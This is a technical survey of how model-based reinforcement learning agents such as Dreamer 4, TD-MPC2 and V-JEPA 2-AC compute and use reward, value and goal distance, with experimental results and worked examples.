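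This result doesn't show whether the reward gradient or the narrow experience caused the failure. An agent that only runs forwards collects little data on running backwards, and changing which gradients train the model can't make up for that. Since stopping the reward gradient made so little difference in DreamerV2, narrow experience seems the more likely cause. If so, to make a world model reusable, the designer would have to not only keep reward out of the weights but also make sure that the agent's experience covers more than the current task.

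Keller and colleagues use a similar arrangement with DreamerV3, including separate actors and critics for exploration and for the task. Dreamer 4 also trains its world model before it adds reward, but it learns from recorded video instead of exploring.

### Dreamer's answers to the five questions

| Question | Dreamer 1 to 3 | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes the reward on real steps? | The environment | The agent's own networks while it explores; afterwards, a reward function that the designer supplies |
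| What does imagination use? | Predicted rewards and learned values | Predicted novelty at first, then predicted task rewards, with learned values in both phases |
| Does the error in predicting reward change the world model? | Yes by default, but the agents work nearly as well without it | Not during exploration, or when the agent takes on a task without new experience |
| How much of the score comes from learned value? | Usually most of it | Usually most of it |
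| Can a designer replace the reward without retraining the rest? | No; the actor and critic need retraining, and the model may lack the relevant experience | The world model can stay, but the reward predictor, actor and critic must be new |

Replacing only the reward predictor would not immediately change how any of these Dreamer agents behaves, because the actor doesn't use the predictor when choosing actions. The actor would keep pursuing the old task until it had been trained on the new one using trajectories imagined by the world model. PETS, by contrast, uses its reward function at every decision, so a new function takes effect at once.

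## Dreamer 4, where reward is added after the world model

Plan2Explore learns its world model before it has a task, but it has to explore to collect the data. Dreamer 4 learns from recordings of people playing instead. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) taught it to find diamonds in Minecraft without letting it play the real game during training. They used 2,541 hours of play by OpenAI contractors. The recordings contain the screen, the mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of game events such as mining a block or crafting a tool.

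In the earlier Dreamer agents, reward affected the world model partly by determining where the agent went. That can't happen in Dreamer 4, because the recordings existed before anyone chose a reward. The players' aims still shaped the data, which causes a problem later in training.

Training has three phases, and reward enters in the second.

### Phase one: video and actions

The tokenizer network compresses each frame into 256 short vectors, called tokens. It learns by reconstructing frames that have some patches hidden, and its weights stay fixed after this training. The dynamics model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and actions. Each prediction starts as random noise, which the model removes in four steps, so different noise can produce different futures.

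Neither network receives a reward or a task in this phase, and the dynamics model needs actions for only a small part of the video. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's accuracy improved 85% as much as it did with the full set of actions by one measure of image quality, and just as much by another. The model learned about Minecraft mostly from video alone. A person playing inside the finished model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model the researchers tested.

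### Phase two: tasks and rewards

Hafner and colleagues then defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log, placing a furnace and mining a diamond. They used the event log to add a reward for each task to the recordings at the steps where the player accomplished it. The researchers therefore chose which events counted as successes, and the game determined when those events occurred.

To learn from these labels, the transformer gets an extra type of token, the agent token, which takes a task as input. Small output heads use the result, h_t, to predict the current action and reward and those of the next eight steps:

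loss = −Σₙ ln p(a_(t+n) | h_t) − Σₙ ln p(r_(t+n) | h_t), for n = 0 to 8

The action term trains a policy to imitate the players, and the reward term trains a reward predictor. Training on video prediction continues at the same time.

Tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention. In Dreamer 4, agent tokens can attend to the frames and actions, but no other token can attend to the agent tokens. The task can therefore affect the predicted future only by changing which actions the policy chooses.

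Hafner and colleagues call this rule crucial for avoiding causal confusion, in which a model treats something that accompanies an outcome as its cause. Suppose every recording in which the corridor robot reached its charger is labelled "charge". A model given that label might predict that the robot arrives even after a step in the wrong direction, and a policy trained in this model would then earn its reward whatever it did.

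### What one-way attention leaves open

One-way attention controls which information enters a prediction, but it does not stop the reward error in phase two from changing the weights that predict the next frame. The reward prediction depends on the agent token, which depends on the frame tokens. The transformer computes the frame tokens with the same weights it uses to predict the next frame, so the gradient of the reward error reaches those weights.

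In the earlier example with one shared weight, a single training step on the reward error moved the predicted position from 1.0 to 1.1. One-way attention would not have prevented this. It would only ensure that the predicted position is the same whether the task is "charge" or "park", at 1.0 before the step and 1.1 after it. Preventing the change requires a stop-gradient. Dreamer 4 instead relies on continued video training to keep the predictions accurate.

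The tokenizer is better protected, because it stays fixed while the reward predictor trains. Hafner told the TalkRL podcast that the team had also tried sending action and reward gradients into the tokenizer. This worked, but in Minecraft it helped too little to justify the complexity. Hafner expects that designers will eventually train all the parts together for efficiency, so this separation may not last.

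### Optimistic generations

Successes are rare in the recordings, so for the later phases Hafner and colleagues drew half of the sequences at random and half from those in which a player accomplished one of the tasks. The policy learned to imitate only the successful half. The dynamics model trained only on the random half, to avoid "optimistic generations", meaning imagined futures that turn out too well.

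Suppose one in five attempts to find iron at a certain depth succeeds, both in reality and in one half of the training data, while nearly all attempts in the successful half do. A dynamics model trained on equal numbers of attempts from each half would predict success about 60% of the time, so the expected reward for a policy trained inside it would be about three times the real one.

This precaution has the same gap as one-way attention. The imitation and reward errors are still calculated on the successful sequences, and training to reduce either one changes weights that the dynamics model also uses.

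Such optimism is common in robot world models. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) took action sequences that had succeeded and altered them so that they should fail, for example by loosening the robot's grip or releasing an object too early. They checked whether the model's predicted video still showed a success. The bias toward predicting success was widespread across the 12 model configurations they tested, and they link it to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

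Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to correct the bias in existing models. They altered successful action sequences, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and trained the models on the results. On 484 new failures in one group of simulated tasks, a model trained only on the standard data predicted success for 80%, compared with an average of 38% for four corrected models.

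Lower optimism did not always mean better predictions. On another group of tasks, a repaired model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes, so it would have looked excellent in a test that used only failures. The model was just as pessimistic on these tasks before the repair.

*Optimistic World Models* (2026) instead adds optimism deliberately, to encourage exploration. It modifies DreamerV3 and a similar agent, STORM, with a training loss that pushes the dynamics model towards predicting outcomes that bring more reward than expected. An agent that keeps playing can discover that such a prediction was wrong, but Dreamer 4 can't because it never tries its plans in the real game during training.

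### Phase three: practice in imagination

In the third phase, Dreamer 4 practises in futures that the world model generates from recorded frames. The transformer and the reward head stay fixed, and only the policy head and a new value head learn. All the rewards in this phase are predicted, whereas DreamerV3's critic also trained on stored real rewards.

The parts that learn in phase three are small. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, an independent reproduction by the programmer vijayabhaskar-ev that learns to catch a ball in a cup, stores the world model with its policy and reward heads in a 507 MB file. The policy and value heads from phase three take up 7 MB. Hafner and colleagues found that training the whole transformer in this phase brought small additional benefits but took more computation. It also required continued training on video, reward and imitation so that the network kept those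 abilities.

The policy learns from whether an imagined return is above or below the value head's estimate, but not from the size of the difference. If the estimate is 0.50, returns of 0.52 and 0.90 encourage the chosen action equally. This lets one policy learn tasks whose returns have different scales. It also means that a small reward error can matter more than a large one. An error that lowers the 0.52 return by 0.03 causes the update to discourage the action, while an error that lowers the 0.90 return by 0.30 doesn't change the direction of the update.

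Before this phase begins, Hafner and colleagues freeze a copy of the policy that learned to imitate people. A penalty then discourages the new policy from moving far from the copy:

penalty = 0.3 × KL(new policy ‖ frozen copy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose the new policy chooses each of two actions half of the time. The penalty is 0.07 if the copy would choose the first action 20% of the time, and 0.48 if it would choose that action 1% of the time. The policy is therefore penalized more heavily for often choosing actions that people almost never took.

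The TalkRL interview gives an example of the penalty's purpose. In imagination, the agent tried to craft pickaxes from rock types the real game doesn't accept, and the world model produced a pickaxe. None of the players had tried this, so the recordings contained no evidence that it fails. On the project's website, Hafner and colleagues report that the reward model accurately identifies success even in imagined scenes, but as with PETS, accurate scoring doesn't help when the predicted scene is wrong.

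Hafner also described an unpublished experiment in which the team let the agent play the real game and added the recordings to its training data. After a few rounds, a much weaker penalty was enough. The penalty therefore compensates for gaps in the data, but it also changes the agent's objective, so Dreamer 4 gives up some predicted reward to stay close to a learned model of human play.

### What each phase contributed

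Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in 1,000 episodes of the real game. Each episode lasted up to an hour and started in a random world with no items. The agents took their tasks from a fixed list of 25 steps, which began with mining 10 logs and making 20 planks and ended with the diamond.

The list supplies much of the long-term planning. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 20 steps per second, a reward loses half its value for about every 12 seconds of delay. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond, and 0.997^24,000 is practically zero. A reward for the diamond alone would therefore do almost nothing to reinforce cutting down the first tree. People wrote the list and can read and edit it.

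| Item obtained | Imitation from scratch | Imitation using the world model | Full Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Starting from the world model raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9% before the policy had practised for any reward. Imagination training then raised it to 29.0%. It hardly changed the rate for the stone pickaxe, which the imitating agent already made in most episodes, but it did make the agent faster, as discounting encourages. The average time to reach the stone pickaxe in successful episodes fell from 8.9 minutes to 6.7.

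The full agent found diamonds in only 7 of its 1,000 episodes, and the imitating agent found none. If the two were equally likely to find diamonds, all seven would go to the same agent less than 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. OpenAI's earlier agent, which learned to imitate 270,000 hours of web video, never made even a wooden pickaxe in these tests.

The table doesn't show how reward affected the world model, because the agent in the middle column had gone through phase two, where the reward error changed its transformer as well.

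### A test with and without reward gradients

Hansen and Wang tested this directly on a reproduction of Dreamer 4 with 350 million parameters, about a sixth the size of the original. They first trained it without reward on 200 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures and simple video games. They then continued training the dynamics model for 30,000 steps in two versions, one without reward and one with a reward head whose gradients flowed back into the dynamics model. The table gives averages on new recordings from all 200 tasks.

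| Measure | Without reward | With reward | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of redrawn frames (dB) | 35.67 | 35.68 | Higher |
| Improvement over repeating the last frame (dB) | 3.01 | 3.14 | Higher |
| Error with shuffled actions relative to error with the true ones | 1.67 | 1.62 | Higher |
| Change when a predicted frame is decoded and encoded again | 1.306 | 1.318 | Lower |
| Instability of a prediction as noise is removed | 0.304 | 0.286 | Lower |
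| Variation between predictions from different noise | 0.515 | 0.510 | Lower |

Hansen and Wang found no significant difference. The first row was unlikely to change, because it measures the tokenizer. The third row measures how much the model relies on the actions. A ratio near 1 would mean it predicts almost as well with the wrong actions. The last three rows are warning signs of what Hansen and Wang call hallucination, predictions that look plausible but are wrong.

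A weak reward signal is a less likely explanation here than in the stop-gradient test on DreamerV2. Hansen and Wang divide each error by a running estimate of its size, as Hafner and colleagues do, so the image error shouldn't overwhelm the reward error just because it is larger.

However, the test measures only general prediction quality. It doesn't show whether the model became more optimistic about rewarded outcomes or harder to adapt to a new reward. Averaging over 200 tasks could also hide improvements on some and losses on others. And the reward head was added after 180,000 steps of training without reward, so the result may not apply to agents that learn reward from the start.

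Changing the data had a larger effect in the same study. The original training sampled every frame equally, so tasks with long recordings dominated. Hansen and Wang then trained the dynamics model for 30,000 more steps, sampling every task equally. The action ratio rose by 0.27, and the improvement over repeating the last frame rose by 0.68 dB. Some of these gains may come from the extra training. Still, the result agrees with the evidence from Plan2Explore that a world model's training data matters more than whether reward gradients reach the model.

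### Later designs

Later researchers have taken different approaches. *DreamFormer* (2026), a paper on a robot agent, argues that learning reward jointly with the dynamics ties the model's representations to a single task. It trains the world model on unstructured play without reward, then rewards the policy for imagined sequences that stay close to an expert's in latent space. This removes the reward labels, but the measure of success depends on a learned latent space. *Dream to Remember* (2026) scores imagined states using classifiers that stay frozen while the policy adapts.

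*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) returns to joint training for the Minecraft diamond task. Its overall objective combines the errors for reward prediction, images, dynamics, policy and value.

Phase one can also be used without the later phases. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes an open reproduction whose developers released the tokenizer and dynamics model in July 2026, before the stages that add imitation and reward. Anyone who builds on these models can choose the reward later.

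Reward labels may be harder to obtain outside games. Minecraft can log when a player crafts a pickaxe, but a kitchen has no event log to record that a robot has washed a cup. Hafner has since founded Embo, which develops AI for general-purpose robots.

### Dreamer 4's answers to the five questions

| Question | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|
| Who computes the reward on real steps? | The game's event log, which the designers turn into labels for recorded human play |
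| What does imagination use? | Predicted rewards and learned values, with a penalty for departing from learned human behaviour |
| Does the error in predicting reward change the world model? | Only in phase two, when it changes the transformer but not the tokenizer |
| How much of the score comes from learned value? | Nearly all of it when the imagined sequence contains no success |
| Can a designer replace the reward without retraining the rest? | Switching between the 20 tasks needs no retraining; a new reward needs new heads, but the world model from phase one can stay |

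Dreamer 4 is more flexible than the earlier Dreamer agents because its policy takes the task as an input. A designer can switch the task from mining iron to collecting logs between steps. Adding a new rule, such as a penalty for cutting down trees, would require repeating phases two and three with new labels. The designer could start from a saved copy of the phase-one model, which was trained without reward. But that model might make poor predictions for the new task if the players seldom did anything like it.

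## TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2, learned reward against distance to a goal

Dreamer 4 needed reward labels from a game's event log. In a real room, a photograph of the finished job is often easier to supply than reward labels. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner from Meta, uses such a photograph instead of a reward, and scores each plan by how close its predicted result is to the photograph. TD-MPC2, from the University of California San Diego, scores plans with a learned reward and a learned value. Both search over action sequences at every decision, as PETS does, but in a latent space.

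### How TD-MPC2 learns and plans

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) presents an agent for continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as the force at each joint. The agent has five networks: an encoder h that turns an observation into a latent state z, a dynamics model, a reward head, a value function Q and a policy. Q(z, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state z and then following the policy.

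There is no decoder. All the networks except the policy train together on stored experience, to reduce

loss = Σ_t λ^t × [ ‖ẑ_(t+1) − h(s_(t+1))‖² + reward error + value error ]

where ẑ is the predicted latent state and h(s) is the encoding of the observation that really followed. The sequences are only three steps long and λ is 0.5, as Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, so each step counts half as much as the one before.

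A stop-gradient keeps the encoding of the real observation from moving towards the prediction. Nothing blocks the reward and value errors, so they shape the latent state, as they do in MuZero. The reward head learns from the rewards the environment gave. The value function trains towards

q_t = r_t + γQ(z_(t+1), p(z_(t+1)))

where r_t is again the real reward and p(z) is the action the policy proposes. A slowly changing copy of Q supplies the second term.

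TD-MPC2 searches similarly to PETS, except that some candidate sequences come from the policy and the score is learned. The score is the sum of the predicted rewards plus the discounted value of the state where the sequence stops.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the three predicted rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the final value is 60:

score = 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.99² × 0.7 + 0.99³ × 60 = 1.78 + 58.22 = 60.0

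The predicted rewards supply 3% of the score. If Q overestimates the value of one sequence's final state by 10%, that sequence's score rises by 5.8, more than three times the sum of its predicted rewards.

With the same settings throughout, TD-MPC2 learned 104 simulated tasks and outperformed DreamerV3 in all four collections they came from.

### One agent for 80 tasks

Hansen and colleagues also trained a single agent on 80 tasks, using 545 million stored steps from 240 single-task agents. Each task has an *embedding*, a short vector that the agent learns along with its weights, and all five networks take it as input. The average score out of 100 rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million.

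A user can switch TD-MPC2 between trained tasks by swapping the task embedding, as with Dreamer 4's task input. But Dreamer 4's one-way attention keeps the task input from affecting the predicted future, whereas TD-MPC2 also feeds the embedding to its encoder and dynamics model. TD-MPC2's 80 tasks involve different bodies and objects, so the embedding has to encode these as well as the goal. Hansen and colleagues found that similarity between embeddings reflected the body and objects more than the goal, such as walking or running. Because one vector represents both the world and the goal, the design doesn't guarantee that changing the goal leaves the predicted physics unchanged.

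TD-MPC2 needs more training to handle a task outside the 80 it was trained on. Hansen and colleagues trained a smaller agent on 70 tasks, then fine-tuned the whole agent separately on each of 10 others. After 20,000 steps, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch.

### When the planner and the policy diverge

TD-MPC2 chooses actions with both a planner and a policy. The planner acts in the environment, while the policy supplies the next action in the value target. Q therefore estimates the return from following the policy, though the planner may behave very differently. Wang and colleagues found that the policy was about as good as the planner at making a simple two-legged figure run, but much worse with a humanoid or a dog.

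In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the value estimates with the reward the policy actually earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a standing one-legged figure, 231% too high for a trotting dog and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid.

TD-MPC2 overestimates values because its planner, rather than its policy, collects the data. The policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values, including some whose values are too high. An agent that followed its policy would try those actions, earn less than expected and correct the estimates. TD-MPC2's planner often chooses other actions, so the stored data contain few of the policy's choices, and the errors persist and carry over into later value targets.

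Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small map that has two end points, one of them overrated. When the planner starts on the left, one step of lookahead is enough for it to take the best route every time, so it never visits the overrated end point and never corrects that point's value. When it starts on the right, the uncorrected value leads it to the worse end point.

A large average error doesn't always ruin a plan, because an error that all candidate plans share cancels out when the planner compares them. Lin and colleagues also prove that looking ahead H steps multiplies the effect of value errors by at most γ^(H−1). With γ = 0.99 and three steps, the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%.

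Value estimates that are too high for the policy they describe can still be too low for the planner. Wang and colleagues argue that a value learned for a weak policy misjudges what a stronger planner could achieve from the same state. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested this using actions from a much stronger agent. A TD-MPC2 trained without its planner greatly underestimated the value of those actions and gave nearly the same estimate for every episode. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, because its random samples include actions the policy would miss.

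Researchers have tried several remedies, which differ in how much real reward reaches the value function:

- TD-M(PC)², from Lin and colleagues, penalizes the policy for choosing actions that the planner would be unlikely to choose. Its value targets still use real rewards.
- BMPC, from Wang and colleagues, trains the policy to imitate the planner. It computes value targets inside the world model, using predicted rewards.
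- PL-MPC, which Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) introduced in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, uses three rewards in each value target instead of one. Depending on where the target starts in a stored sequence, one, two or all three of them are real. The planner also lowers its value estimate for states where several value networks disagree.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues compared these agents on simulated bodies. The table gives average returns for four of their tasks:

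| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, trotting | 394 | 953 | 899 | 885 |
| Humanoid, running | 196 | 358 | 852 | 658 |
| Humanoid, hurdles | 86 | 165 | 199 | 466 |
| Humanoid, hard balancing | 102 | 104 | 98 | 387 |

BMPC did best with the dog even though its value function learned from predicted rewards, so moving further from real reward doesn't necessarily hurt performance. PL-MPC's gains on the last two tasks are large but vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 255 for balancing. PL-MPC also changed three things at once, so the gains can't all be attributed to real rewards.

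The problem persists despite these remedies. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) warns that the mismatch makes value estimates unreliable, especially for planners that look only a few steps ahead. *Fast World Planner* (November 2026) still treats the mismatch as a weakness of this kind of agent.

### DINO-WM and planning towards a picture

A planner that measures its distance from a goal avoids this problem, because it has no value function. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds such a planner on DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had trained on a huge collection of pictures. The encoder stays fixed and turns each patch of an image into a vector. A dynamics model learns from recordings to predict how these vectors change after an action.

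To set a task, the user supplies an image of the desired result. The planner encodes it as z_g and searches for the actions that minimize

cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T is the predicted latent state at the end of the sequence. The search uses the cross-entropy method, as in PETS. No part of the agent trains on reward.

Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with other world models that they trained on the same recordings without reward. They gave each model the same kind of task, reaching the state in a goal image, and measured success from 50 starting points:

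| World model | Maze | Wall with a door | Robot arm reaching | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

TD-MPC2 failed completely. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the missing reward signal, without which it struggles to learn a good latent state. DreamerV3 could still learn from reconstructing images, which agrees with the stop-gradient tests on DreamerV2. Reward and value errors are therefore a main training signal for TD-MPC2's world model, and removing them is a substantial change.

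The opposite experiment keeps the reward-prediction error in training but removes the planner. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to predict rewards and next states, then used its latent states for an ordinary value function and policy. Their agent doesn't plan or simulate future trajectories, but it performed competitively across 118 environments. They suggest that the main benefit of predicting reward and dynamics may be the representation it produces.

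### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robots

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied goal distance to real robot arms. Training has two stages, and neither uses reward.

In V-JEPA 2's first training stage, an encoder with a billion parameters learns from more than a million hours of internet video. A predictor estimates the latent vectors of hidden parts of each clip from the visible parts. Because the model doesn't have to predict pixels, the encoder can ignore details that are hard to predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

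In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while a new network, V-JEPA 2-AC, learns how a robot's actions change the encoded image. It trains on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings include both failures and successes, and training uses no task or outcome labels. An action is the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening between two frames.

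The planner again compares the predicted latent state with the encoded goal image. It adds up the absolute differences instead of their squares:

cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖₁

Each encoded image contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, about 360,000 in all, and they all count equally in the distance to the goal. In the manipulation tests for which Assran and colleagues report the planning settings, the planner planned only one action ahead. It compared 800 candidate actions in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds per action.

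Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy that had learned to imitate recorded demonstrations and received the same kind of goal image. The table averages both laboratories, with 10 trials of each task in each:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
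| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also tests planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model, using distance to the goal in Cosmos's own latent space. In the second laboratory, the robot arm reached the right position in 80% of trials with Cosmos but never completed a pick-and-place task, and each action took four minutes to plan.

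For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three images: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner used the first as its goal for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The images served as the long-term plan, like the task list in Dreamer 4's diamond test. Assran and colleagues note that without the images the planner would have to plan over more steps, which lets prediction errors build up and makes the number of possible action sequences grow exponentially.

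### What counts as close

This design meets two conditions for an external objective. The distance formula is fixed and short enough to read, and the user can replace the goal at any time. A new goal photograph takes effect at the next decision because the agent has not learned values tied to the old one.

But the distance is between two outputs of a learned encoder. Suppose the corridor robot's owner supplies a photograph of it on the charging point with its charging light on, and the encoder reduces each image to two numbers: the robot's position in cells, and 0.01 if the light is on or 0 if it is off. The goal is then (5, 0.01). The robot can reach one of two states:

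- It stops exactly on the charging point but misses the contacts, so the light stays off. The encoding is (5, 0) and the squared distance is 0.0001.
- It stops a tenth of a cell short but touches the contacts, so the light comes on. The encoding is (4.9, 0.01) and the squared distance is 0.01.

The planner chooses the first state because its distance to the goal is 100 times smaller, and the battery stays flat. If the encoder instead gave the light a value of 1, the distances would be 1 and 0.01, and the planner would choose the second state. The formula, the photograph and the owner's wishes are the same in both cases, and only the encoder differs.

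Zhou and colleagues measured how much the encoder matters by building four versions of DINO-WM with different pretrained encoders and the same cost formula. In the block-pushing task, success was 20% with ResNet, 42% with R3M, 44% with a version of DINO that summarizes the whole image in one vector, and 90% with DINO's patch vectors. In the simple maze, all four versions succeeded at least 94% of the time. The researchers retrained the dynamics model for each encoder, so the differences reflect both how well it could predict each encoder's vectors and which images each encoder maps to nearby vectors.

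V-JEPA 2-AC's distance is also an imperfect guide to single movements. In one reaching test, the correct move was 10 cm to the side, but the predicted distance was smallest for a move of about 5 cm. The planner can correct for this because it plans again after every action, and it brought the gripper within 4 cm of the goal in all three reaching tests. Performance also depends on camera placement, because the model must infer the directions of movement from the image. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

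A photograph also specifies more than its owner intends. If a coat hangs in the corridor when the owner takes the picture, its later absence adds to every plan's distance from the goal. This does no harm if the robot can't affect the coat, because the increase is the same for every plan. If the robot could move the coat, putting it back would become part of the task. A photograph can also leave out what matters most, such as the battery's charge.

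### LeWorldModel and straighter paths

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC rely on large pretrained encoders. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small encoder and dynamics model together on recordings of the environment, still without reward. The difficulty with training them together is *collapse*, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector. Prediction is then perfect, but every state is at distance 0 from every goal.

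LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a second term in its training loss, which pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and did better at pushing a block, but somewhat worse at handling a cube in a more complex 3D scene.

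The term that prevents collapse also affects which states count as close, because it sets how far apart the encoder spreads them. LeWorldModel did worst relative to its rivals in the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that this environment has too little variety to fill a high-dimensional latent space evenly, which may leave the space poorly organized.

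They also tested which changes raise the model's prediction error. Suddenly moving an object to another place raised it significantly in all three environments, whereas changing an object's colour caused a smaller rise that wasn't significant. This evidence is indirect, because the test didn't measure distance to a goal, but it suggests that an encoder could represent a red cube and a blue cube in the same place as nearly the same state. That would be a serious mistake if the user had asked for the red one.

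Another line of work changes the shape of paths through the latent space. A short-sighted planner needs the distance to fall as the robot makes progress. If the latent path from cell 1 to cell 5 bent round into most of a circle, cell 1 could lie closer to the goal than cell 3, and the robot would stay where it was. *Temporal straightening*, which Ying Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, penalizes such bends. Timor and colleagues give the loss as

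curvature loss = 1 − cosine of the angle between two successive latent steps

Two steps in the same direction have a loss of 0, and a right-angled turn has a loss of 1. Timor and colleagues prove that the loss is small when the latent step changes slowly from one state to the next. LeWorldModel's paths became straighter during training without any such penalty, and ended up straighter than those of PLDM, an earlier model with a smoothness term.

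Straighter paths make distance a better measure of progress along routes like those in the recordings, but they don't add a light to the encoder's representation if the encoder leaves it out.

### Reward and value return

Some tasks, such as keeping to the speed limit or patrolling, have no final image to aim for. They need a score for every step, but the goal distance in these planners scores only the end of a plan. Distance also fails when a robot must first move away from its goal, for example to get around a wall, unless the planner looks far enough ahead or a person supplies intermediate images.

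In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) score plans both by learned reward and by distance to a goal. Their encoder is invertible, so it discards nothing and can turn any latent state back into the exact image. For Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, they trained the world model without reward and froze it. They then trained small output heads to predict reward and the end of the game. A planner using these heads passed 100 pipes, the limit of the test, in all ten games.

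The order of training keeps reward errors out of the world model, but the heads can use only what the model already represents. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of heads on two world models that used LeWorldModel's training method, and the better of the two passed one pipe.

For robot tasks with a goal image, Li and colleagues returned to using distance to the goal. They found that it isn't enough for an encoder to keep all the information, because that doesn't determine which differences dominate the distance. They added a training term that predicts the robot's action from two successive latent states, which makes the encoder more sensitive to changes that actions cause. In a test where each model had to pick one of 50 action sequences for putting a mug on a plate, theirs picked a successful one in 46% of scenes, compared with 23% for LeWorldModel. The added term is still a designer's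 decision about what should count as close, even though it contains no reward.

In the same study, Li and colleagues trained a policy and a critic in imagination for the Atari game Boxing, as Dreamer does, using reward heads on a frozen world model. The policy started as an imitation of recorded play and improved on that starting point in all three runs. However, using a critic reintroduces the problem of outdated values, which distance planners avoid.

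Hansen and colleagues suggest treating the distance between an observation and a goal as one form of reward for an agent like TD-MPC2, which would be another way to combine the two approaches. The agent's reward head would then learn to predict a number that already depended on another network's encoder.

### The five questions for both planners

| Question | TD-MPC2 | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
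| Who computes the reward on real steps? | The environment | There is no reward; a person supplies goal images |
| What does planning use? | Predicted rewards and a learned value | A fixed distance formula, applied to the outputs of learned networks |
| Does the error in predicting reward change the world model? | Yes, and the model learns poorly without the reward and value errors | There is no such error |
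| How much of the score comes from learned value? | Usually most of it | None |
| Can a designer replace the reward without retraining the rest? | Only by switching to another task it has trained on | Yes, if an image can show the new goal |

Changing the goal image in V-JEPA 2-AC changes the goal but not how closeness to it is measured. If the planner ignores the charging light, the owner can't fix this with another photograph of the same scene. One remedy is to add a separate detector for the light, which effectively brings back a reward head. The other is to change the encoder, but then the dynamics model also needs retraining because it predicts the old encoder's vectors.

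## Robots that use success classifiers as reward

A robot in a kitchen has no event log like Minecraft's, so its designers have to build the reward. They can write a rule that reads sensors, such as the one that checks the current in the corridor robot's charging contacts. They can also have people label each attempt, or train a network to detect success from camera images. How external such a success classifier is depends partly on how the designers connect it to the world model.

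### DayDreamer's four robots

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, ran DreamerV2 on four physical robots, without simulators or demonstrations. Each robot had a reward with a fixed formula:

| Robot | Task | Reward on real steps |
|---|---|---|
| A1, four-legged | Roll over, stand up and walk | Five terms for posture and forward speed, adding up to at most 14 |
| UR5 arm | Move balls from one bin to another | 1 for grasping a ball, −1 for dropping it in the same bin, 10 for placing it in the other bin |
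| XArm | Move a soft object between bins | The same as for the UR5 |
| Sphero Ollie, on wheels | Drive to a fixed point | Minus the distance to that point |

The posture terms in the A1's reward come directly from its joint angles and orientation. For the two arms, a partly closed gripper counts as a grasp, so anything that held the gripper partly open would produce the reward. The Sphero's reward formula is also fixed, but applying it requires locating the robot first.

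The A1's reward also sets the order in which the robot learns. The robot earns up to 1 point each for being upright and for having its hips, its shoulders and its knees in a standing position, and up to 10 for speed. Each term counts only while all the earlier ones are at least 0.7, so a robot that is half upright earns 0.5 however well it moves its legs. One that stands correctly but drifts sideways earns 4 + 5 = 9, and one that walks straight ahead at half the target speed earns 4 + 7.5 = 11.5. The A1 rolled onto its feet within 5 minutes, stood up 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour.

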